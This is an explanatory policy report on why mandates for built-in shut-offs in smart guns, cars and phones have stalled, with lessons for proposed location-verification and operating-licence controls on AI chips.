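# Why mandates for remote-disable technology have stalled, and what that means for AI chips

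## What counts as a remote-disable mandate

A remote-disable function lets someone other than the user remotely stop a device from working. For example, the owner of a stolen phone can lock it, and a car lender can keep a borrower's engine from starting. A mandate legally requires makers or sellers to build in a function. American lawmakers have tried to mandate shut-offs of various kinds in handguns, cars and smartphones. Since May 2025, members of Congress have also been debating security functions for AI chips, the processors that developers use to train and run AI systems.

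Most public debate uses the phrase "kill switch" for any built-in shut-off. The phrase is a poor guide because it covers both a phone lock that the owner controls and an alcohol sensor wired to an ignition, which raise quite different worries. It is more useful to ask who triggers the shut-off, whether the command comes from outside the machine, and whether the law requires it.

### Who triggers the shut-off

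The owner controls a phone lock, and if it works as intended, it harms only a thief. Under the California Legislature's *2017 California Code* (2017), any smartphone made since 1 July 2015 and sold new in the state must include a way to make its essential features unusable to an unauthorised user once the phone receives a command.

Makers of many other connected products can also disable them remotely. Bricking means making a device permanently or indefinitely unusable through software, and customers usually learn that this is possible when it happens to them. Consumer Reports and U.S. PIRG (2024), two consumer organisations, asked the Federal Trade Commission for guidance on "software tethering", in which a product keeps depending on software the company controls after the customer has paid for it. They objected to companies bricking devices and to companies moving existing features behind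 a subscription. These are business decisions that no mandate requires.

Lenders can also disable cars remotely. *Introducing the Internet of Torts*, by the law professor Rebecca Crootof, describes starter interrupt devices, which let a finance company "boot" a car within days of a missed payment. Governments have this kind of control less often, though the idea of giving it to them is old. In 2008, the security writer Bruce Schneier noted in *Kill Switches and Remote Control* that OnStar, an in-car communications service, would soon let police shut off a subscriber's engine.

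An interlock blocks a machine from operating until some condition is met. The check happens inside the machine, so no official or company employee has to send a command. The familiar example is the ignition interlock, a breath tester that a convicted drunk driver has to blow into before the car will start. *In-Car Breathalyzers Have Stopped 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts* (Walford, 2026) cites Mothers Against Drunk Driving's count of more than 5.7 million blocked starts since 2006, including over 336,000 in 2025.

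### Two interlocks that critics call kill switches

Smart guns and impaired-driving systems are interlocks, although critics have popularized the term "kill switch" for both.

A smart gun, which New Jersey law calls a personalized handgun, is a firearm built to fire only for an authorised user. One of the pistols now on sale reads the holder's fingerprint and face. The New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 130*, the 2002 act that set out to make such guns compulsory, defines a personalized handgun by technology that "automatically limits its operational use" and that nobody can readily deactivate. The act lists "remote control" among the acceptable technologies, between touch memory and fingerprints, but the list ends with "other automatic user identification systems", which suggests that the drafters were thinking of ways for a gun to recognise its owner. A maker could have complied without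 giving anyone else a way to switch the gun off.

The car mandate is similar. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 orders the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, to require technology that detects an impaired driver and can "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". Detection has to be passive, meaning the driver does nothing to activate it. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, reproduces the full definition, which includes no role for a police officer, a carmaker or anyone else at a distance.

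The label "kill switch" persists anyway. NRA-ILA (2023), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, has applied it to smart guns. Reason Foundation's *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn't ready* uses it in its title and criticizes the car rule. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* rebuts social media posts that had taken the label literally.

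The critics are wrong about the mechanism, but their worry about what comes later is more reasonable. NRA-ILA is guessing at motives when it presumes, in *"Smart" Guns*, that gun-control supporters want to build in a device that would allow guns "to be disabled remotely". But a car with a mobile data connection and a circuit that can hold the engine might need little beyond new software to accept a command from outside. Someone who distrusts the people who would write that software has grounds for concern, even though neither legislature asked for this capability.

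### AI chips, compute and export controls

An AI chip is a processor designed for AI workloads. Governments are mainly concerned with the expensive chips used in data centres, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). GPUs were built to draw images, but around 2010 to 2012 researchers found that they were also very good at training neural networks. Developers now link thousands of them to train a leading model, and the resulting processing power is called compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is the easiest ingredient of AI for governments to control. Anyone can copy data, algorithms or a finished model, but a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, and regulators can count chips and measure what they do.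 A handful of companies also dominate the key steps of design and manufacture, so rules that bind a few firms affect most of the world's supply. The paper also warns that controlling compute could reduce privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power, among other risks, and it recommends leaving small-scale computing unregulated.

Export controls are the main way the United States already uses this leverage. These rules require government permission to send certain goods abroad, and since 2022 they have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The controls apply to the people who sell and ship the chips, but a smuggled chip still works normally. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips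 into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

That gap is the reason for on-chip governance, meaning functions built into AI chips or their firmware that report on, verify or restrict how people use them. The mildest version is location verification, which checks that a chip is where its export authorisation requires it to be but does not stop anything by itself. The Chip Security Act, the best-known bill, is about this kind of check. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for it, quotes a clause that forbids reading the bill as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A stronger version is an operating licence, a cryptographically signed permission that a chip needs, and must renew, to keep working. The issuer could then shut down a chip on another continent by declining to renew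 its licence. Sastry and colleagues include hardware-based remote enforcement among their illustrative policies, but note that they disagree with one another about which of those policies would be desirable.

| Device | Who triggers the shut-off | Local or remote | Required by law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart gun | The gun's own sensors | Local | New Jersey passed a mandate in 2002, later repealed |
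| Impaired-driving system | The car's own sensors | Local | Congress ordered a standard in 2021; NHTSA has not issued it |
| Phone anti-theft lock | The owner | Remote | Yes, in California |
| Bricked device | The maker | Remote | No |
| Car with a starter interrupt | The lender | Remote | No |
| AI chip with location verification | Nobody; the check only reports | Remote | Bill before Congress |
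| AI chip with an operating licence | Whoever issues the licence | Remote | No |

The phone lock is the only technology in the table that is both remote and already required by law, and the phone's owner controls it. So the American record has no finished example of an operating-licence mandate, which would require a function that lets a company or government switch off equipment belonging to someone else. Guns and cars are useful precedents for the fights that follow when a legislature tells manufacturers to build products that can block their own use, but they are weaker evidence about remote control itself.

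### Four kinds of objection

Political objections come from organised opponents and from companies that expect to lose sales, and they can make a product fail even when it works perfectly well. Fortune's *Smart guns* (2015) withholds the surname of a man called Doug because people had threatened the last two dealers who tried to sell the same smart gun and had set out to ruin their businesses. As for lost sales, the first reader to comment under Schneier's essay joked about buying Chinese-made cameras and music players, which presumably would not have the feature. Exporters of AI chips have to take seriously the risk that customers will buy elsewhere for the same reason.

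Liability objections are about who pays when a shut-off goes wrong. Suppose an alarm company disables a customer's system over a billing mistake and burglars come that night. In *The Internet of Torts*, Crootof (2019) argues that current contract and tort law tend to shield companies from liability for this sort of harm, where a car, alarm or implanted medical device abruptly stops working because the company interfered remotely. A mandate complicates liability further, since the maker can fairly reply that it only installed the shut-off because the government required it.

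Reliability covers breakdowns, hacking and false positives, meaning a shut-off or refusal when the user has done nothing wrong, such as a sober driver's car not starting. Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, and NHTSA warns that even a drunk-driving detector with 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors annually, counting both the drunk drivers it missed and the sober ones it stopped. The agency does not explain how it calculated this range, which may well be too low, since one error per thousand trips would come to about 227 million. For personalized handguns, the concerns in the Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026), a yearly review for the state's legislature, include dead batteries and tampering, which might defeat the lock or even turn a pistol into an automatic weapon.

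Civil-liberties objections concern surveillance and punishment without a hearing. According to Crootof, a borrower who missed a car payment might once have paid a late fee or arranged a deferment, and repossession usually followed only after two or three consecutive missed payments. A lender with a starter interrupt can disable the car first, leaving the borrower to dispute the decision without it. Schneier raised broader questions, including who has the authority to limit a device, what prevents them from abusing it, and whether the owner can override them. Surveillance is a concern because a system often has to monitor people to determine whether to block their use of a device. A camera that checks whether a driver is drunk also monitors sober drivers, and NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), the notice that opened the rulemaking, has a separate heading for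 privacy and security.

The weight of each objection depends largely on who controls the switch. A lock that only the owner can trigger raises few questions about punishment. An interlock has no distant operator to abuse it, but it can still strand an innocent person. The stated reason for an objection may also differ from the likely motive. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, has called mandatory chip tracking "potentially infeasible", which is a reliability objection. Yet Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a congressman's account that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him they could do it. Commercial interest may explain why the group objected, but its engineering concern could still be sound.

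### What "stalled" means

A mandate has stalled if legislators never enacted it, if they enacted it but it is not in force, or if they repealed or weakened it.

The car rule remains law but is not in force. Congress gave NHTSA three years from November 2021 to issue a final standard, with a possible extension of up to three more, and the agency has told Congress that the technology is not ready. The Dallas Express' *Ready for Your Next Car to Decide if You're Too Impaired* reports that in January 2026 the House rejected an attempt to block the mandate's funding. New Jersey's 2002 smart-gun act would eventually have barred dealers from selling most handguns that weren't smart guns. Legislators repealed it and passed a weaker law, *NJ S101*, which set up a commission to write performance standards and a state roster of approved models. According to NRA-ILA, the new law requires dealers to stock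 at least one approved smart gun within 60 days of the first model reaching the roster, but lets them keep selling other guns.

For now, chip tracking belongs among the mandates that have not been enacted. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, wrote on 18 November that negotiators were working on the bill as part of the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes, and that the final text was due in December. If the provision survives, Congress will enact a duty to verify where chips are, but a compulsory operating licence will still be only a proposal.

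## Smart guns and New Jersey's 2002 law

In 2002 New Jersey legislators passed the Childproof Handgun Law to speed up the development of smart guns. By 2014 its sponsor, State Senator Loretta Weinberg, was conceding that it had done "the exact opposite of what we really intended to do". MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* reported that the law's critics agreed. Both the statute's wording and the guns themselves help explain the law's failure.

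### How a gun recognises its owner

A smart gun can fail to fire for its owner, perhaps during a break-in, or it can fire for a child or a thief. Reducing one error increases the other. If a designer loosens the recognition so that the gun always fires for its owner, it is also more likely to fire for a stranger.

Engineers at the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT), a public university that has worked on smart guns since 1999, tried to build a gun that recognises its owner's grip. Their prototype had 32 tiny sensors in the handle. Donald Sebastian, the university's head of research, said in WHYY's *A Jersey mystery* that its recognition rate was upwards of 99%. The sensors have to survive the heat and shock of every shot, and the owner's grip can change. Scott Bach, who runs the NRA's official affiliate in the state, asked what happens if the owner has injured the hand the gun is set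 to recognise.

The German company Armatix made a pistol, the iP1, that fired only when a radio chip in a matching wristwatch was within 10 inches, according to the New Jersey Attorney General's *Attorney General's Report to the Governor and the Legislature* (2014). Anyone who grabbed the gun close to the owner's wrist could therefore fire it, and the owner couldn't if the watch was in another room. The Trace, a news site that covers gun violence, reports that magnets could also defeat the lock. NRA-ILA's *"Smart Guns," Dumb Policy* (2023) refers to a "kill switch" in the iP1 that third parties could use. The attorney general's description of the gun mentions only a timer and a PIN code entered on the watch, which would leave control with whoever has the watch.

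Biofire, a Colorado start-up, makes the pistol that reads fingerprints and faces. It has a fingerprint sensor in the grip and an infrared face scanner at the rear of the slide. The gun unlocks when either one recognises a registered user and locks again when the user lets go, according to the advocacy site Smoking Gun's *Biofire Ships First Smart Guns to Customers* (2024). It can therefore still unlock if the user's finger is wet or face is covered. One battery powers both sensors and the electronic trigger, so the gun presumably can't fire when the battery is flat. Biofire says a charge lasts for months in normal use. The gun has no Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or GPS, according to Biometric Update's *Biofire will avoid triggering regulation as biometric 'Smart Gun' reaches pre-orders*, so nobody can switch it off remotely.

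### How one delivery could start a ban

The 2002 law did not set a date for the switch to smart guns. The New Jersey Legislature tied the date to the arrival of the first product, in four steps:

1. Every six months, the attorney general had to report whether personalized handguns were available. One production model, delivered to one dealer in any state, was enough. A prototype did not count.
2. On the first day of the 24th month after a positive report, the attorney general would order the State Police to draw up a list of approved models.
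3. The police had up to six months to finish the list.
4. From the first day of the sixth month after that, dealers could sell only personalized handguns and antiques. Knowingly breaking the rule was a crime.

Press accounts give the delay as either 30 months or three years because it depended on how quickly the police produced the list. The ban would have taken effect after about 30 months if they had produced it at once, and after about 36 if they had used all their time. The law exempted sales to police and the armed forces, as well as sales for certain shooting competitions.

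If a shop in Maryland agreed to stock a small company's working smart gun, the delivery could start the countdown in New Jersey even if no customer ever bought the gun. When the countdown ended, New Jersey dealers would have to stop selling almost all the handguns they carried. Gun owners could prevent this without winning a vote or a lawsuit, as long as no shop in the country took delivery. A boycott could ensure that, since a shop earns little from one unproven model and depends on its regular customers. Large manufacturers had even less reason to go first, because a successful smart gun would have helped to ban their own ordinary pistols from the state.

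David Kopel, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, made much the same point to MPR News, asking who would want to sell a smart gun on those terms. Some of the law's supporters saw the problem too. Bryan Miller, who helped lead the campaign for it, told WHYY that he had accepted the delay as a compromise to get the bill passed. He believed the gun companies knew how to make smart guns and had responded to the law by refusing to. Advocates later discussed a fixed deadline instead. That would have ended the industry's ability to block the mandate, but if engineers had missed the deadline, New Jersey's dealers might have had no new handguns they could legally sell to the public.

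The countdown also depended on a finding by the attorney general. Bearing Arms' *NJ gun owners dodge new 'smart gun' regs* (2014) complains that the state ignored its duty to report for 12 years. So neither a company thinking of shipping a gun nor the people trying to stop it could be sure whether shipping it would trigger the ban.

### From Smith & Wesson to Armatix

Gun owners were hostile to smart guns before New Jersey passed its 2002 law. In 2000 Smith & Wesson agreed with the Clinton administration to develop smart guns and make other reforms, hoping to fend off liability suits. Gun groups organised a boycott. According to CBS News, factories closed, workers lost their jobs, and no big American gunmaker pursued the technology for some time afterwards. Smoking Gun blames the NRA for starting the boycott and says it almost bankrupted the company, which already had a working prototype.

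The New Jersey law gave this hostility a more specific target. In 2014 two shops, Engage Armament in Maryland and another in California, announced that they would stock the iP1. Andy Raymond, co-owner of the Maryland shop, hoped to reach people who had never wanted a gun in the house because of their children. Both shops received many angry calls and messages from people who saw the law as an attack on the right to bear arms. Raymond reported several death threats, and both shops dropped their plans to sell the gun.

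The threats were indefensible, but the fear of a ban was realistic. In May 2014 the Brady Campaign, a gun-control group, sued to make the attorney general declare the iP1 a personalized handgun, which would have started the countdown. That November, according to NRA-ILA's *N.J. Attorney General Rejects Brady Campaign Bid to Trigger Handgun Ban* (2014), the acting attorney general, John Jay Hoffman, found that the iP1 did not meet the definition. The statute allowed radio tags but required that only an authorised user be able to fire the gun, and the iP1 would fire for anyone within range of the watch. Hoffman therefore never had to decide whether the gun was reliable.

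Under the state's interpretation, the gun that provoked the threats would not have triggered the ban. Nobody could have known that in the spring, and the finding did little to reassure the next company, because designs closer to what the legislature had asked for were riskier to sell. In 2016 Armatix was preparing the iP9, a $1,365 pistol with a fingerprint reader, and NRA-ILA warned that it might trigger the ban even though the iP1 had not.

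Weinberg had already offered to repeal the mandate if the NRA publicly agreed not to obstruct the technology. In 2014 she said she had received no reply.

### The 2019 law and Biofire's refusal

Governor Phil Murphy signed Weinberg's replacement in July 2019. Blannelberry's *NJ Gun Stores Must Now Sell Smart Guns* reports that he said at the signing that the old law had put "enormous" pressure on manufacturers not to do the necessary research. Once the state commission approves a first model, each dealer must stock an approved gun, display it with a sign explaining its features, and take orders for the others on the roster. A dealer who runs out has 21 days to order more. The New Jersey Legislature set fines of up to $500 for a first offence and $1,000 for a second, then a six-month licence suspension.

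This threatens dealers much less than losing their ordinary stock would, but approval of the first product still triggers it. Biofire opened pre-orders in April 2023, and its founder, Kai Kloepfer, told The Trace that there was "not a world where Biofire will be applying for inclusion". He said he wanted good relations with gun shops and that forcing extra paperwork on them would damage those relations. Supply was another reason, because New Jersey has more than 300 gun shops and Biofire was years away from being able to fill wholesale orders.

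It was unclear at the time whether the Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission could list a gun without its maker's agreement. The commission settled this in June 2023 with its *Performance Standards and Qualifying Criteria Resolution* (2023). The last of the resolution's nine criteria requires the manufacturer, or an authorised distributor or dealer, to submit the gun or consent to its submission, so a company that wants nothing to do with the mandate can now stay out of the process. The commission also considered making applicants show that they could supply every dealer in the state, but decided against it, according to its *Public Session Meeting Minutes* (2023).

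The commission has moved slowly. The 2019 law allowed six months for appointments, but the New Jersey Governor's Office announced appointments in April 2021 (*Governor Murphy Announces Appointments to Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission*). The members began meeting in 2022. After agreeing on the criteria, they still had to write testing protocols and create an application process. In April 2025, the New Jersey Attorney General's page *Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission (PHAC)* still described the commission as "creating a process" and listed only the 2023 criteria. There is no sign that it has approved a gun since. As of late 2026, New Jersey dealers apparently still have no duty to stock a smart gun, more than 20 years after the state first tried to make smart guns compulsory.

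Biofire went ahead without the mandate, shipping its first smart guns on 6 August 2024 at $1,499 each. It was still promoting the pistol at a gun show in 2026 (Luke C., 2026, *Biofire's Fire-By-Wire 9mm Smart Gun*). Sales figures are scarce. According to an unofficial copy of NBC News' *America's first biometric 'smart gun' is finally here*, the company said it had "thousands" of paid customers before it delivered its first guns to them. That is a respectable start for a new company, but a tiny share of the millions of handguns Americans buy every year.

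### Objections to the mandate

The NRA and the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the industry's trade association, say they oppose the mandate, not the technology. The NRA said in a review of the iP1 that it "is happy for the marketplace to pass its own judgment". In a 2015 statement quoted by Blannelberry, the NSSF objected to forcing shops to carry smart guns to create demand that "we frankly do not yet see".

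*Smoking Gun* answers that the NRA's supposed neutrality did not help Smith & Wesson. This is fair but not decisive, because Smith & Wesson had promised smart guns to a government in a deal over lawsuits, which is different from an ordinary commercial decision. Biofire is a better test of whether the industry means what it says, and so far the industry has been fairly civil to it. The NSSF has accepted Biofire as a member, and its trade magazine, SHOT Business, reported the launch as a routine product announcement in *Biofire Debuts Smart Gun* (2023).

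Weinberg has compared her original law to rules requiring seat belts and airbags, which also took effect despite a reluctant industry. But a car-safety rule normally binds every manufacturer from a certain date, so no company can delay it for everybody by declining to invent something, as gun makers could under the 2002 law. Weinberg also thought that makers should care more about building a good product than about whether shops had to carry it. Kloepfer plainly disagrees, and so does Margot Hirsch, president of the Smart Tech Challenges Foundation, which supports technology to reduce gun violence. Hirsch called the first law well-intentioned but said of the second that legislators "didn't learn their lesson". She also complained that the new commission had no true subject-matter experts, which seems harsh, since its members included the inventor of a biometric gun lock.

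### Reliability and demand

Lawrence Keane of the NSSF worried in 2014 about batteries and electronics failing in an emergency. There is little evidence on this, and most of it comes from people with a stake in the answer. Sebastian's figure of more than 99% for NJIT's grip sensors was given without the number of trials or details of whether the testers wore gloves, had wet hands or were under stress. It also measured only recognition, in a prototype that still needed much more engineering before it could be sold.

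The NRA's range test of the iP1 is more detailed, though the NRA opposed the mandate. A trained user needed 20 minutes to pair the pistol with its watch for the first time. After that, the pistol needed at least seven button presses and 12 seconds before it could fire, and misfires were common. For home defence, the 12-second delay matters most because it is part of the design and would remain even if the pistol worked perfectly.

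Biofire's prototype twice failed to fire for its authorised user in a 2023 demonstration for Reuters, according to Verdict. Kloepfer blamed pre-production parts. The failure rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts, and production guns may well be more reliable. Kloepfer told Lee Williams of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, to expect the gun to be about as reliable as a Glock 19, a popular ordinary pistol, but Biofire was not allowing independent reviews at the time.

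A proper test would compare a smart gun with similar ordinary guns and count every failure by the same rules. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, drafted such rules in *Draft Failure Definitions and Scoring Criteria*. None of the results above come from such a test.

The 2002 act required a smart gun to be as reliable as its maker's ordinary guns, or to meet general industry standards if the maker had no ordinary guns. When the commission later looked for industry standards, it found only a voluntary one about dropping and mishandling guns. The commission's nine criteria require a smart gun to resist unauthorised users and not to go off when mistreated, but none expressly requires it to fire when its owner pulls the trigger. NRA-ILA was right to complain about this omission, although the testing protocols could have fixed it.

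Evidence about demand is no better. The NSSF cites a national poll in which 74% of respondents thought that smart guns would not be reliable for protection and over 80% said that they would be unlikely to buy one. Smoking Gun points out that the NSSF neither names the poll nor provides a citation, so readers can't check the sample or the questions. The two answers are probably connected, since someone who expects the gun to fail has no reason to buy it. That person might reconsider if police officers carried smart guns for a few years without trouble, but in 2014 no law enforcement agency had signed up to do so. A poll of the general public could also miss the buyers Raymond wanted to reach, who might not own a gun.

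### Who pays when a gun fails

Manufacturers also had reason to fear that a working smart gun would make it easier to sue them over ordinary pistols. In American product-liability law, a plaintiff who claims a design is defective often has to show that the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one. This was hard to show for an ordinary pistol while nobody sold a childproof alternative. Once somebody did, a lawyer could present it to a jury as evidence that the defendant could have done the same.

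Congress removed much of this danger in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. The act blocks most civil suits against gun makers and dealers over harm caused by someone else's criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun. It allows some design-defect claims, but not when the gun was fired by a deliberate act that was also a crime. Courts can read that limit broadly. In *Adames v. Sheahan* (2009), the Illinois Supreme Court applied it to a 13-year-old who had killed a friend with his father's pistol, believing it was unloaded. The court threw out the design claims that the victim's family had brought against the manufacturer, Beretta.

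After 2005, therefore, a rival's smart gun posed much less of a legal threat to companies that made ordinary guns. But the act also weakened the pressure that had pushed Smith & Wesson into its agreement. A company that faces few lawsuits over children and thieves firing its guns has less to gain from making a gun they can't fire.

The shield probably gives little protection to the maker of a smart gun that fails to fire for its owner, since nobody has misused the gun. In WHYY's *NJ lawmaker hopes to revive interest in developing 'smart' guns*, Alexander Roubian, president of the New Jersey Second Amendment Society, asked who would be liable if an owner pulled the trigger in self-defence and nothing happened. A speaker quoted by Bearing Arms argued that New Jersey law would not let the owner sue the state, even though the state had required the gun. The owner would then have to sue the manufacturer,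 which may be a start-up with little money. Armatix eventually filed for bankruptcy.

### How much of the delay the mandate caused

It is hard to name a finished gun that the law kept off the market between 2002 and 2013. NJIT had a recognition system but no production pistol, and in 2014 Sebastian still thought the remaining engineering problems would take up to two years to solve. The best support for Miller's claim that companies were holding back is Smith & Wesson's prototype, but the boycott that hurt the company came two years before the law. The law may have scared off investors and large manufacturers during this period, but that damage would be almost impossible to measure because there would be no cancelled product to count.

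The mandate is much more clearly to blame for what happened in 2014, when two shops that were willing to sell the iP1 gave up after threats from people angry about New Jersey's law. Without the law, some Americans would probably have bought the gun. But they would have found that it took 12 seconds to get ready and that a magnet could defeat it, so it's doubtful that the iP1 would have won over many others. Armatix was already selling it in Europe, where a sale could not start New Jersey's countdown. According to a Fortune headline from May 2015, the "smart gun leader" was in a restructuring like a Chapter 11 bankruptcy. Losing the American market may have contributed to that.

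Even people who wanted smart guns did not think the law was the only obstacle. In 2016 Hirsch said smart guns were still a long way from the market and that change would probably take decades (Fortune, *How close are we to smart guns*, 2016). The legislature removed the threat of a ban in 2019, and Biofire did not deliver a gun until five years later.

Smart guns were already a difficult product, and the 2002 law probably made American shops afraid to sell them at all, at least for a few years. The lack of a dependable gun seems to explain more of the two-decade delay than the law does. It is still uncertain how much weak demand contributed, because Americans had little chance to buy a good smart gun until August 2024. Biofire's sales over the next few years should be better evidence of demand than any polling so far, provided that the company keeps its pistol off New Jersey's roster.

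## Impaired-driving technology in new cars

The United States has already tried requiring an interlock in every new car. From 15 August 1973, NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator, required 1974 models to have a device that kept the engine from starting until people in the front seats had operated their seat belts. In October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed a law that barred the agency from requiring the device, even though it had roughly doubled belt use in new cars by then. Congress could also end the requirement for drunk-driving detectors that it passed in 2021, although so far that requirement has had a different problem.

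### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

NHTSA's first choice was protection that needed no action from the passenger, mainly airbags. From January 1972, carmakers could install it or add a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in front was not wearing a belt. Nearly all of them chose the buzzer. Drivers silenced it by buckling the belt behind them or knotting it. The interlock was a stopgap meant to defeat those tricks, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review of belt technology. The starter would work only if the person latched the belt, or pulled out more than four inches of it, after sitting down.

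The agency did very little testing first. The board found only one study that NHTSA had paid for, on rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in ordinary cars, about half of trips in cars with either of two buzzer systems, and 56% of trips in cars with the interlock. The difference between the buzzers and the interlock was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car.

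Among people who owned their cars, belt use was much higher with the interlock than with the buzzer. Observers at 138 sites in and around six cities found that 59% of drivers in 1974 models with interlocks wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 models with buzzers. A later NHTSA survey of 19 cities found rates of 67% and 28%. But the gains shrank as owners disconnected the interlock or found ways around it.

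Only 11% to 14% of Americans wore seat belts in the early 1970s, according to Marist Poll. The interlock therefore got in the way of most people who bought a new car, even if they only wanted to let the engine idle. Marist Poll adds that the technology made many drivers feel controlled. They wrote to Congress in large numbers, and according to TIME's *SAFETY*, the "volume and vehemence" of the letters impressed members of the House, who voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement.

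NHTSA replaced the seat-belt interlock with a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. Researchers then watched drivers leaving a rental lot at Phoenix airport and found that 13.1% wore lap and shoulder belts with the new reminder, compared with 12.8% with no reminder. In a 1978 survey, the public preferred automatic crash protection by two to one over measures that forced people to change their behaviour, including fines. Yet by 1992 state belt laws covered 93% of the population, and those laws, backed by police enforcement, raised belt use much more than the chime did.

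An impaired-driving detector has one big political advantage over the belt interlock, because a sober driver never notices it if it works perfectly. But frequent mistakes will annoy the same law-abiding majority that wrote to Congress in 1974.

### What Section 24220 requires

Section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure law lets carmakers use either of two methods or combine them. The first is to "passively monitor the performance of a driver" and "accurately identify whether that driver may be impaired". The second is to measure whether the driver's blood alcohol concentration has reached the federal benchmark of 0.08 grams per decilitre. With either method, the car must then be able to prevent or limit its own operation.

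The choice matters because the two methods detect different things. An alcohol sensor checks whether a driver's blood alcohol is over a set limit. If that limit were higher than Utah's 0.05, the sensor could let someone drive there illegally at 0.06. Performance monitoring detects bad driving or signs of it, which may come from alcohol, exhaustion or a medical emergency.

The standard would cover only passenger vehicles built after it takes effect, so nobody would have to modify an older car. The definition does not give anyone outside the car control over it, but it also does not specify what "limit" means, which could be capping the car at a low speed rather than shutting off the engine.

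Congress required the rule to satisfy the Safety Act, the general law on vehicle standards. Under that act, a standard must be practicable, meet a safety need and be written in objective terms. A carmaker must be able to know in advance whether a car will pass NHTSA's test. The Secretary of Transportation can extend the deadline only by deciding that no standard can meet those conditions yet.

### Breath, touch, cameras and steering

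A passive breath sensor draws in air from around the driver and shines infrared light through it. Alcohol and carbon dioxide absorb different wavelengths, so the sensor can measure both. The carbon dioxide level shows how much the driver's breath has mixed with the rest of the air in the car, which lets a computer estimate the alcohol concentration in the undiluted breath. This is hard to do within seconds when the windows are open or a drunk passenger is in the next seat.

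A touch sensor, perhaps in the start button, shines infrared light into the driver's fingertip and analyses the reflected light, whose spectrum changes if there is alcohol in the tissue. NHTSA and a carmakers' coalition have been developing breath and touch sensors since 2008 through the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS) programme. Several states have put DADSS breath sensors in government vehicles, but the driver has to direct a breath at them, so they are not yet passive sensors of the kind the 2021 law requires.

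Cameras can detect drunkenness less directly. Many new cars already have one pointed at the driver to catch drowsiness or inattention, and software can check the driver's eyes and face for signs of drunkenness. The car can also analyse its own movements, such as drifting within a lane. These methods need little new hardware, but a tired driver may look and steer much like a drunk one. NHTSA pointed out in its 2024 notice that the right response also differs, because an alert may help a drowsy or distracted driver pay attention but won't reduce a drunk driver's impairment.

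Another drawback of steering data is that a car can collect it only while moving. Preventing a parked car from moving is fairly safe, but a car that detects a drunk driver on a motorway has to respond while that driver is still at the wheel. NHTSA warns that stopping in a traffic lane could have serious unintended consequences.

### NHTSA's missed deadline

NHTSA began the rulemaking on 5 January 2024 with an advance notice, a document that asks the public questions before the agency proposes a rule. The options were to detect alcohol, monitor the driver for impairment, or do both. The agency left out drugs other than alcohol because it considered the technology and tests too immature. It included drowsiness and distraction, partly because cameras might also detect them and partly because of the number of deaths they cause. The agency estimated that distraction caused about 12,400 deaths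 in 2021 and alcohol about 12,600.

NHTSA received more than 3,000 distinct comments. It had not proposed a rule by 15 November 2024, the deadline for a final one. A full three-year extension would run to 15 November 2027. In the meantime, the law requires the agency to report to Congress at least once a year and include an expected timetable. It reported in December 2024 and then not until February 2026, and the "Anticipated Timeline" section of the second report contains no dates.

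According to the 2026 report, NHTSA had reviewed the available technology in two studies and found no commercial product that could detect alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. The agency said the error rate near the legal limit was still "unacceptably high". It knew of no product whose maker claimed to come close to 99.9% accuracy.

NHTSA also needs a repeatable way to test the cars. Volunteers who have been drinking can't provide one because people absorb alcohol differently, so the agency has built a prototype machine that imitates an impaired person's breath. It is considering a similar device for touch sensors. The next step would be to learn how conditions inside a real vehicle affect the readings, but no production vehicle has a breath or touch alcohol sensor for the agency to study. Carmakers have little reason to install an expensive sensor before they know what test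 it must pass. New Jersey's smart-gun law also depended on one company acting first, but a carmaker that did so would not trigger a ban on its competitors' products.

### The arithmetic of false positives

NHTSA's estimate of the errors at 99.9% accuracy combines false positives with false negatives, in which the system fails to detect a drunk driver. The agency's 2026 report also includes the figures needed to separate them: 227 billion driving trips a year and a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode is one trip, about one trip in 1,800 involves a drunk driver.

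Suppose that every car has a detector that is right 99.9% of the time for drunk and sober drivers alike:

1. Of the 127 million drunk trips, it stops about 126.9 million and misses 127,000.
2. The other 226.9 billion trips are sober. It wrongly stops one in a thousand of them, or about 226.9 million.
3. In total it stops about 353.7 million trips, and 226.9 million of those, or 64%, have a sober driver.

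So almost two-thirds of lock-outs would hit sober people, even though the detector makes a mistake only once in a thousand trips. The general formula is:

Sober share of lock-outs = (1 − p) × f ÷ [(1 − p) × f + p × d]

Here p is the share of trips with a drunk driver, f is the chance that the detector stops a sober driver, and d is the chance that it stops a drunk one. When p is tiny, even a small f locks out more sober drivers than drunk ones. False alarms can also outnumber correct detections in any constant check for something rare, including a check on AI chips in a large cluster.

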